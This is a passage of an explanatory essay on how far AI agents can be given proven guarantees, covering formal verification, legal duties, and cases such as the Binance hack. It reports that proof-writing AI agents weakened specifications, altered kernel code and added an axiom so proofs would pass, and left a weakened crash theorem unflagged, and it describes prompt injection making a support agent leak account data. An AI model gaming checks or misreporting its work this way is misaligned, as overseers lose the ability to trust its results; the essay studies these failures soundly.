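This is a different standard of evidence from the one seL4 used, although McCann writes that they are the same. McCann describes seL4 as a specification in the Haskell programming language that its developers tested against C code. Klein and colleagues did use a Haskell prototype, but they then proved that the C code refines the specification generated from it. McCann later calls the Haskell stage a step towards full verification, which is more accurate. seL4's proof exposed 144 defects in C code that people were already using, which shows how much the difference between testing and proof can matter.

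### When an assumption turns out to be false

A proof can rest on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. Mashin keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the previous entry. If an old entry is changed, it should no longer match the hash stored in the next one. McCann proves that any such change is detectable, assuming that different inputs always have different hashes.

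No real hash function satisfies this assumption. The widely used SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so some inputs must share a hash. Engineers rely on the weaker belief that nobody can find two such inputs in practice. This belief is reasonable for SHA-256 because decades of attacks have failed, but nobody has proved it.

AI systems have recently become good at finding weaknesses of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

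On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. The US government's newer standards, chosen to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but because the newer standards replace methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, the weaknesses are probably in older methods for those jobs and not in hash functions such as SHA-256.

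Suppose the office company's gate sends results early only if the finance director has digitally signed an approval. The company could prove that the gate never sends results early without a valid signature. If an attacker learned to forge signatures, the gate would accept them and the proof would still be correct, because a forged signature would pass every test in the specification.

The two companies note that the weaknesses have always existed, so any proof that relied on one of the affected algorithms made a false assumption from the start. A company that uses such proofs should keep a list of their assumptions and design its systems so that it can replace an algorithm quickly. The announcement doesn't affect the seL4 and xv6 kernel proofs, because they don't depend on cryptography.

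### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

Until recently, proof took too much work to be practical for most software. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* still described language models as struggling with theorems from seL4. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, had used AI agents to verify a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes their proof of xv6, a small Unix-like system of 6,657 lines of code that universities use for teaching.

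The work took two researchers 102 days. Their subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude cost less than $3,000, and they also rented cloud computers. Even if both had worked on nothing else, they would have spent about 0.56 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4, or 11 excluding work on its reusable tools.

The two projects differ too much for an exact ratio to be meaningful. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had years of experience with verified systems and could use better tools. Their theorem also covers the compiled program running on several processor cores at once, which is harder in some respects than what the seL4 team proved in 2009. But it doesn't show that programs keep making progress, or that secrets can't leak from one program to another. Even so, their project took far less human labour.

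Updating the proof also now takes much less work. The researchers updated it 26 times for new versions of xv6. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts, and the slowest took 12.2 hours. Most of these changes to xv6 were minor, so they aren't comparable with the seL4 change that took a person-year. But even a minor change to xv6 can move instructions around in the compiled program and break proofs throughout the kernel, which would be tedious to repair by hand.

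The main theorem describes what the system may show on its screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system may print "hello world" or one of a few error messages. The theorem also covers an untrusted program in a sandbox, much like a script written by an AI agent. Such a program can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files it received access to when it started. It can still print anything, including a fake prompt, until the computer restarts. For the office company, a system with this kind of proof would protect the gate's files from the agent's scripts, but it wouldn't keep the results secret.

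### What people still have to check

The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and specification. Rocq checks the proofs, so people don't need to read most of those lines, but someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, and the agents sometimes caused problems there.

Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file. Agents would often weaken the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes so much that the proof no longer showed anything useful. One agent, assigned to prove a function correct, didn't notice that the function had a bug. It changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant, Rocq, accepts without proof. In response, the researchers put specifications in separate files and had Rocq list every axiom the main theorem depended on.

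In the most serious case, near the end, the agents had proved that files survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it didn't cover the files that were on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished, expecting a yes.

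A proof assistant can't catch such a mistake, because the proof is valid. The defence is a final theorem short enough to read and close to what users care about. The statement about the screen depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 0.3% of the whole development, and on a further 21,000 lines that model the processor. seL4's abstract specification was 4,900 lines long in 2009. The two counts include different things, but comparing them suggests that a careful person has to read about as much as before, while writing the proof takes far less effort.

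*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that generative AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) applies the distinction to cryptography. Anyone can check an attack that recovers a secret key by running it, but a claim that an attack is slightly faster than earlier ones may need a formal proof, and experts then have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

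AI can help with this checking too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents review each other's designs, and the reviewers found problems that the first agent had missed for two days. They also used failed proofs to find what was wrong with a draft specification. But people still had to choose most of the important concepts, such as treating the disk's contents as files and folders instead of raw blocks.

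A company could use these methods on its own enforcement layer. An email gate is much smaller than a kernel, so proving its code correct may soon cost less than testing it thoroughly. The company would still need someone to read the specification closely enough to catch errors like the missing @ sign.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would extend proofs from software to the effects of AI on the outside world. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, such as a chance of serious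 harm below one in a million.

The world model is the main addition to the approach used in seL4 and Mashin. The office company's gate needs only a description of requests, recipients and dates. A guarantee that no outsider learns the results by any route would also need a model of the people involved, such as a director who reads the agent's summary on a train where another passenger can see it.

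Critics object that such a guarantee can be no better than the model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the systems that matter most for AI risk, such as human bodies and societies, are too complex to model or measure precisely enough for such proofs. The seL4 project likewise says of its own work that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need to be checked by other means. For example, a cosmic ray can violate these assumptions by changing a memory cell.

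Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be imperfect. It can include uncertainty, and it can be conservative, meaning it allows for more possibilities than the world contains. If a system is safe under every possibility in the model, nobody needs to know which one is true. While the system runs, software can also compare events with the model's predictions and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode when they differ. That would help with gradual failures, but not with harm that occurs before the software detects a mismatch.

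The xv6 project gives some evidence for both sides, because it has the same three parts on a small scale. The world it models is a computer, its specification describes the screen, and its verifier is Rocq. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with a software emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip design, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the model assumed that the disk handled requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator sometimes reordered them. The proof effort also exposed an error in the official processor model that would have let one core restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn.

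If a model of a computer needs this many corrections, a model of a hospital or a financial market will need far more. Computers have written specifications and engineers can repeat tests as often as they like, whereas a market has no specification and the people in it may change their behaviour in response to the AI system.

But the researchers corrected the disk model in the way Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. They let the model handle requests in any order and then repaired the proof, which now holds for every order. This worked because a set of requests can be ordered in only a limited number of ways, and the kernel could handle all of them. In a less predictable setting, a model broad enough to include everything that might happen would probably also include disasters that no action could prevent. The verifier would then have to reject every plan, including doing nothing.

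Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding this line of research in 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Progress in AI has since helped the verifier most, as the xv6 proof shows. The other two parts depend more on knowledge of the world and on agreement about what counts as harm, so making proofs easier to produce helps them less. The approach looks most promising where engineers already have tested models, such as for electricity grids, industrial machinery and software.

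## Harm done through permitted actions

Even if the office company proves its email gate correct and closes every way around it, the agent can still do serious harm. The policy may permit the wrong thing, or someone may get the agent to use its permissions on their behalf. Several agents that each obey their own rules may break a larger rule together. Sometimes the harm lies in what a permitted message says, or in a failure to act. A better gate would not prevent these harms, so the company needs other remedies, only some of which come with a guarantee.

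### A policy that permits the wrong thing

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to its code. It raised about $150 million from investors in the spring of 2016. On 17 June, an attacker began withdrawing ether, Ethereum's currency, and took about 3.6 million, worth roughly $50 million.

The contract handled a withdrawal in this order:

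```
check that the investor has a balance
pay out the balance
set the balance to zero
```

The attacker's account was a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the contract updated the account's recorded balance. Every request therefore passed the balance check, and Ethereum executed the code exactly as written.

Swapping the last two lines would have prevented the theft. If the developers had written down the rule that no investor may receive more than their balance, and tried to prove that the code obeyed it, they would have found the mistake. But the fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description in plain language. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate.

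Investors got their money back because the contract's code kept the attacker from moving the ether for 27 days. In that time, Ethereum's developers and most of its users agreed on a one-off change to the blockchain's records, which moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim it. A minority objected that Ethereum had promised to run contracts as written, and they kept running the unchanged version as Ethereum Classic. They had a point, since the rescue depended on overriding the enforcement that investors had relied on.

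The office company could also have its gate hold every outside email with an attachment for an hour. It can guarantee the delay, but somebody still has to notice the mistake in that time. Delays and reversible actions therefore only lower the risk from a wrong policy. A correct specification restores the guarantee, but only for the mistakes its writers thought to exclude.

### Permissions used on someone else's behalf

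A *confused deputy* is a program that has been tricked into using its permissions for someone else. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system folder, which also contained the billing records. A user who couldn't change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The operating system correctly allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that folder.

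An AI agent that serves many people can easily do harm through permitted actions. A junior employee who can't open the finance folder could ask the office agent for a summary of the quarter. The agent can open the folder and the reply stays inside the company, so the gate that checks its actions allows it. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that reads a support ticket containing an attacker's instructions and then discloses account data. Reading tickets and answering questions are both part of its job. Their rule requiring a check before any use of personal data wouldn't establish who was asking for the data.

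A more direct remedy is to give the agent only permissions that the requester also has. The junior employee then couldn't get anything from the agent that they couldn't open themselves. Similarly, a customer service agent could look up only the account of the customer who had logged in. This gives a guarantee if the enforcement layer correctly identifies the requester, which it doesn't when an attacker has taken over an employee's computer.

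That happened at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, where attackers stole about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers used a compromised employee's computer and one of the company's AI tools to gain control of two other engineers' devices. By 3 November, Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and replenished 98% of the affected assets. It promised that customers would not bear the loss. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

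It's unclear whether the AI tool was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance didn't specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it. If the tool had wider permissions than the employee whose computer the attackers controlled, it was a confused deputy. If it only did what the employee could already do, the attackers were impersonating the employee, and limiting the tool to the employee's permissions would not have stopped them.

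The transfers are a clearer example of misused authority. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi pointed out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that no keys had leaked and that Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals. Protecting the key does little to stop attackers once they control software that has permission to sign.

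Narrower permissions would have given the attackers less to misuse. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal says the misuse of the company's own AI tool was the new element of the attack, while overly broad deployment permissions were among the familiar ones. Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that some permissions had loosened during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Binance now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require. This lowers the risk but can't eliminate it, because some of an exchange's software has to be able to move money.

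A spending limit would cap the loss even if the attackers had every valid credential. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. If the signing system had capped total transfers at $100 million in any hour, the attackers could have taken at most $400 million in that time. This would be a structural guarantee, as long as the limit covered every wallet and the stolen credentials couldn't be used to raise it. But a tight limit would also delay customers on days of heavy legitimate withdrawals.

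### Agents that break a rule together

Banks keep a barrier between their advisory and trading staff so that nobody trades on confidential knowledge of a client's plans. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an advisory agent reads the file on a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Its permissions allow both actions. If the trading agent's reply contains information related to the deal, the advisory agent then holds information from both sides of the barrier, even though neither agent has broken a rule of its own.

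The example is hypothetical, but the three CaMeL agents that together leaked data from a database followed the same pattern.

A policy can catch the breach at the bank only if it uses the record that all the bank's agents share. In the version Kaptein and colleagues propose, the record lists how sensitive the data in each active task is, which barriers apply to it, and which agent has delegated work to which. Once the record shows that the advisory agent has read the deal file, the gate stops that agent from delegating to the trading agent.

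Suppose the advisory agent asks a scheduling agent for help, and the scheduling agent passes part of the task to the trading agent. The scheduling agent has never opened the deal file, so a rule that considers only what each agent has accessed would allow the handoff. The ledger already records delegations, so the policy can attach the restriction to the task and apply it to every agent that receives the task.

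Shared state of this kind can restore a guarantee if all the bank's agents use the ledger, the labels on the data are right, and the ledger is up to date before each new action runs. But restrictions spread, so a scheduling agent that serves the whole bank would soon have handled tasks from both sides, and the gate would then block nearly everything it tried. The bank could avoid this by starting a new scheduling agent with an empty memory for each task.

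### Discrimination that local checks miss

Some rules apply to an institution's overall results, but its checks usually examine one component or one decision at a time. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, study this problem in lending. All three work at Santander's AI research lab, and they stress that their model doesn't describe the bank's systems or estimate real effects.

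The model has two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. One group has thin files, meaning short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each component of the lending system calculates a cautious score:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × s + random error

Here, s is the uncertainty for the applicant's group and λ is how strongly the component penalises uncertainty. A component approves everyone whose score reaches its threshold. It always passes its local check, which tests only whether two applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision.

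In the simulation, s is 0.30 for applicants with long credit histories and 0.65 for those with little credit history. With λ at 0.3, the average starting value, the first group loses 0.09 points and the second loses 0.195. If λ rises to 1, they lose 0.30 and 0.65, so the difference between the groups grows from about 0.1 to 0.35 points.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such components over 400 steps and repeated the simulation 20 times. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, with no violation of the local check. In a second version, software monitored the gap, reduced the authority of some components whenever it exceeded 5 points, and applied a correction. This kept the gap at 5.2 points.

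These results are less dramatic than they look. The components are scoring formulas rather than language models, and the gap grows because the simulation makes λ drift upwards. A single component with a high λ would produce a gap on its own, so the discrimination isn't really collective, and comparing that component's approval rates for the two groups would reveal it. The local check missed the problem because it tested for consistency instead of equal results.

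When applicants have to pass several agents' checks, the agents together can exceed a limit on discrimination that each one meets. Suppose three agents check identity, fraud risk and credit, and each passes 90% of one group and 86% of another. Each agent's gap is 4 points, within a 5-point limit. If the three results are independent, 72.9% of the first group pass all the checks but only 63.6% of the second, a gap of 9.3 points. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this combined gap, however well the tests measured outcomes.

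The remedy in both cases is to measure the overall result. The monitor in the simulation measured the gap exactly and immediately, but the gap still went slightly over the limit because the monitor reacted only afterwards. A real bank would have delays and incomplete data on which group each applicant belongs to, so this monitoring would lower the risk of exceeding the limit but not guarantee against it. A gate could enforce the limit exactly, but it would refuse some applicants because of who had applied before them.

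de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also tested an early warning based on how far the system's decisions have moved from an expected pattern:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 when the observed mix of decisions matches the expected mix, and 0 when they don't overlap at all. In simulated episodes, M₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers built the episodes so that harmless decisions shifted first, which favours M₂. M₂ would miss any harm that left the overall mix of decisions unchanged.

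### False statements and refusals

An agent can also do harm by sending a false message through a channel it's supposed to use. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers travelling after a death in the family could claim a discount after buying their tickets, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Answering customers was the chatbot's job, so no permission check would have stopped the reply. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

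An airline could let its AI agent send only approved passages when customers ask about refunds. This would guarantee the wording, but the model could still choose a passage that didn't fit the question. Audits help find these errors. If 1% of 10,000 replies are false, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. By the time of the audit, about 100 customers will have received false information, although the airline can still remedy the harm by honouring what the agent told them.

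Refusing to act can also be harmful. After the theft, Binance suspended withdrawals, so customers couldn't take out their own money. It began to reopen them on 1 November but didn't announce that it had restored them until 26 November. The suspension was probably justified, but it didn't stop every unauthorised transfer on the night of the theft. Binance also had to revoke the attackers' authorisations, and The Straits Times reports that having to build new procedures for this slowed its response.

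In Li and Wang's bank experiment, a summary left out a company's hidden owner, so no agent screened that person. A gate can guarantee that the bank doesn't open the account until the screening is on record. But unless the gate can run the screening itself, the bank can only lower the risk that the screening never happens, for instance by alerting a person when a case has waited too long.

### Who answers for the harm

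When every component has followed its rules, it may seem that nobody is responsible for the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence each other in a loop, such as two medical AI systems and a physician whose decisions feed back into the first system. They require any fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

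- A person or agent bears responsibility only if their action affected the outcome.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one share is above some minimum.
- All the shares add up to 1.

Each AI agent gets a score Λ, which multiplies how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, using the lowest score of any AI agent in the loop. The shares of n participants then add up to at most n(1 − Λ). If that is less than 1, some responsibility is left over, which happens when

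Λ > 1 − 1/n

For three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. At a score of 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so together they bear at most 90%, and at least 10% belongs to nobody.

None of the three worked examples reaches this point:

| Example | Lowest score in the loop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 0.175 | 0.667 |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 0.667 |
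| Government drafting and correspondence | no feedback loop | does not apply |

To get an example above the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga raised the trading agents' autonomy until the score reached 0.700. They also generated 3,000 random systems, which all behaved as the formula predicts. As they acknowledge, this confirms only that the model is consistent, because nobody has yet measured these scores in real systems.

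The second condition causes the most trouble. Suppose a driver runs a red light, with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does. The driver's share of the responsibility can't exceed 0.01, and the victim could hardly have foreseen the accident either, so the shares can't add up to 1. The conditions conflict in an ordinary car accident with no AI involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this below their threshold by assuming that the participants' probabilities always add up to at least 1, which is false for most accidents.

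The opposite problem arises with likely outcomes. If a trading system loses money on 95% of days whatever its agents do, everyone can foresee a loss however autonomous the agents are, so the limit of 1 − Λ can't be right in such cases.

Courts don't divide responsibility this way. Employers are often liable for their employees' negligence even if they didn't foresee it, and manufacturers are often liable for defective products. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss, although the victim collects only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine as a precedent for shared responsibility, and say that assigning responsibility to groups instead of individuals might avoid their result.

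The theorem also assigns no responsibility to anyone outside the loop, because it concerns outcomes that only the loop's members affect. The manager who chose the agents' permissions, the developer who built the agents and the company that deployed them also affect what happens, but the model leaves them out by treating the system's design as fixed. The proof no longer applies once they count as participants, and a court or regulator would often ask about them first.

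The theorem shows why it is difficult to assign blame after a harm by asking who could have predicted it. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues instead assign responsibilities beforehand. In their proposal, the business unit that runs the agents is responsible for their permissions and for what happens to customers. A separate risk team sets limits and questions the measurements, auditors check both, and the board remains accountable for the policy. The office company could do the same on a smaller scale by making the finance director responsible for the release date in the policy and the head of IT responsible for the agent's permissions, without requiring either to predict which email will go wrong.

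## What the law requires and what testing can show

Naming someone responsible for an AI agent's permissions leaves open whether that person must achieve a result or only take proper care. Lawyers treat these as separate duties, and the difference is close to that between a guarantee and best efforts. Most legal duties concerning AI systems are duties of care, so a company has to show, usually by testing, that its remaining risk is low enough.

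### Duties of result and duties of care

UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for private law, recognises both a duty to achieve a specific result and a duty of best efforts in its principles for international contracts. A party with the first duty "is bound to achieve that result", according to the text reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. A party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. A courier who promises delivery by Friday normally owes a result, while a surgeon normally owes best efforts.

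The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the parcel doesn't arrive, the customer only has to show that it didn't. The courier then needs an excuse, such as an obstacle beyond its control that it could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome. A patient who doesn't recover has to show that the surgeon fell below the expected standard. But a duty of care is still binding. According to Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, a party that promises best efforts owes all the efforts that can be expected of a reasonable party in its position.

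When a contract is unclear, the factors UNILEX lists for deciding which duty applies include the wording, the price, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and how much the other party can influence it. Suppose a supplier sells the office company its agent and promises to "keep financial results confidential". A court might well read this as a duty of care, because nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and the company labels its own files. A promise that the agent will have no email tool looks more like a duty of result, because the supplier fully controls which tools the agent has.

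A duty of result determines who is liable for a failure, but it is not a structural guarantee against one. A supplier could promise a result while relying on a well-trained model and buying insurance for the occasional leak. A supplier that owes only reasonable care could meet that duty with a gate that makes some leaks impossible.

### How the main provisions divide

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets detailed duties for those it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The office agent is probably not high-risk while it handles files and email, but it could become high-risk if the personnel department used it to rank CVs. The GDPR applies whenever the agent handles personal data.

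The table sorts the main provisions by their wording. The high-risk duties are in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 14* and *Article 15*, and the prohibitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | Key words | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: facial recognition databases | No "untargeted scraping of facial images" to build them | Result |
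| AI Act, Article 5: sexual images made without consent | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Care, unless making such images is the system's purpose |
| AI Act, Article 9: risk management | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Care |
| AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4): human oversight | "prevent or minimise the risks" | Care |
| AI Act, Article 14(5): biometric identification | No action until two people have confirmed the match | Result |
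| AI Act, Article 15(1) and (4): robustness | "appropriate level", "as resilient as possible" | Care |
| AI Act, Article 15(3): accuracy figures | Declare them in the instructions for use | Result |
| GDPR, Article 25(1): data protection by design | "appropriate technical and organisational measures" | Care |

The duties of result mostly concern things a company directly controls, such as whether it collects images of faces from the web or prints a figure in a manual, while the duties of care mostly concern how an AI system behaves.

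### A standard of care inside a prohibition

A company that scrapes images of faces for a recognition database breaks the Act no matter how carefully it does so. A company can also break the Act without intending to, because the ban on manipulative techniques covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans in July, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this, its provider breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, is therefore wrong to describe all the prohibitions as applying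 whatever safeguards a company uses, though this is right for scraping. It gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The regulation's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Its examples include refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters, all best-effort measures. A provider whose image generator occasionally produces a prohibited image may therefore still comply. Neither the ban nor the preamble specifies an acceptable failure rate.

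### Acceptable risk and appropriate levels

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, until the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own compliance, so in practice it judges first and a regulator may disagree later.

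*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's draft of this test unworkable and argued that it should also consider reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits. The final article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, or address by giving users adequate information, but it still doesn't define "acceptable". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the test using an older standard from safety regulation, under which risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. British employers have worked under that standard for decades, and must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

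On this reading, the law could sometimes require a structural guarantee. If an easily built gate would make a serious leak impossible, a provider that relied on a written instruction instead would struggle to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Article 14 adds human oversight as a further safeguard. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The provider has to build the system to allow this, but doesn't have to ensure that they notice every error. A stricter rule on biometric identification bars the user from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. An enforcement layer could require two signed confirmations, but it couldn't verify whether the second person had looked at the photograph or just copied the first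 person's answer.

Some provisions are less strict than they sound. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against attackers, but their security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

One provision of the Act now also states explicitly that companies don't have to "guarantee any specific level" of AI understanding among their staff. It originally required companies to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support that understanding.

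### Data protection by design

GDPR Article 25 comes closest to requiring rules built into software. An organisation must design its systems to carry out the law's principles effectively, for example by collecting no more data than it needs, but it may take into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Article 25(2) is stricter about default settings, which must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A company can guarantee a default setting, but its general duty is still to take appropriate measures.

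In 2019, hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the breach didn't by itself prove that the agency's security had been inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. The case concerned Articles 24 and 32, which use similar language to Article 25. Under such a duty, a company may escape liability for a leak, but only if it has kept evidence of what it did and why.

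### The dates now in force

Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, gave August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties would take effect. That was correct at the time, but the July amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, give these dates:

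| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans on sexual images, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

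Articles 9, 14 and 15 therefore don't yet bind anyone. The EU said it postponed them partly because technical standards were delayed. Those standards could give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. White & Case notes that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI amendment took effect.

### Company frameworks as promises

Leading AI companies also publish frameworks for handling their most dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes itself as a "voluntary framework". In it, Anthropic makes some specific commitments, such as to publish reports on the risks of its models and to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests at least as robust as the first generation. Other plans are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company will grade its own progress towards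 them.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy promised more. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

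Anthropic can change its policy on its own, whereas changing a contract normally requires both parties' agreement. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Under version 2.2, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic publishes a log of each change, so outsiders can see when a promise has been weakened, but they can't prevent it.

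If Anthropic breaks the policy, employees can report the violation through internal channels, which the company expanded in 2026. A voluntary policy doesn't normally give outsiders a right to sue. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so a breach of the voluntary policy isn't necessarily a breach of the law.

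GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Both points seem right. The old pledge looked like a duty of result, but Anthropic could remove it, and did so before keeping it became burdensome.

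Ordinary customers get even less. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the providers consistently made users responsible for whether the output was correct and lawful. Anthropic's consumer terms offered the service "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. OpenAI agreed to cover some business customers' legal claims, but not if they had disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. The office company could negotiate better terms, but shouldn't assume that its supplier will pay for a leak.

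### What a clean test record shows

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". When a test finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test.

Suppose each action has the same unknown probability p of breaking a rule, and the actions are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

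(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

Suppose the office agent takes 3,000 test actions without a violation. The rule still allows a violation rate as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in a task of 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The test was only as long as three such tasks, and completing three tasks without a violation is weak evidence that a fourth will succeed.

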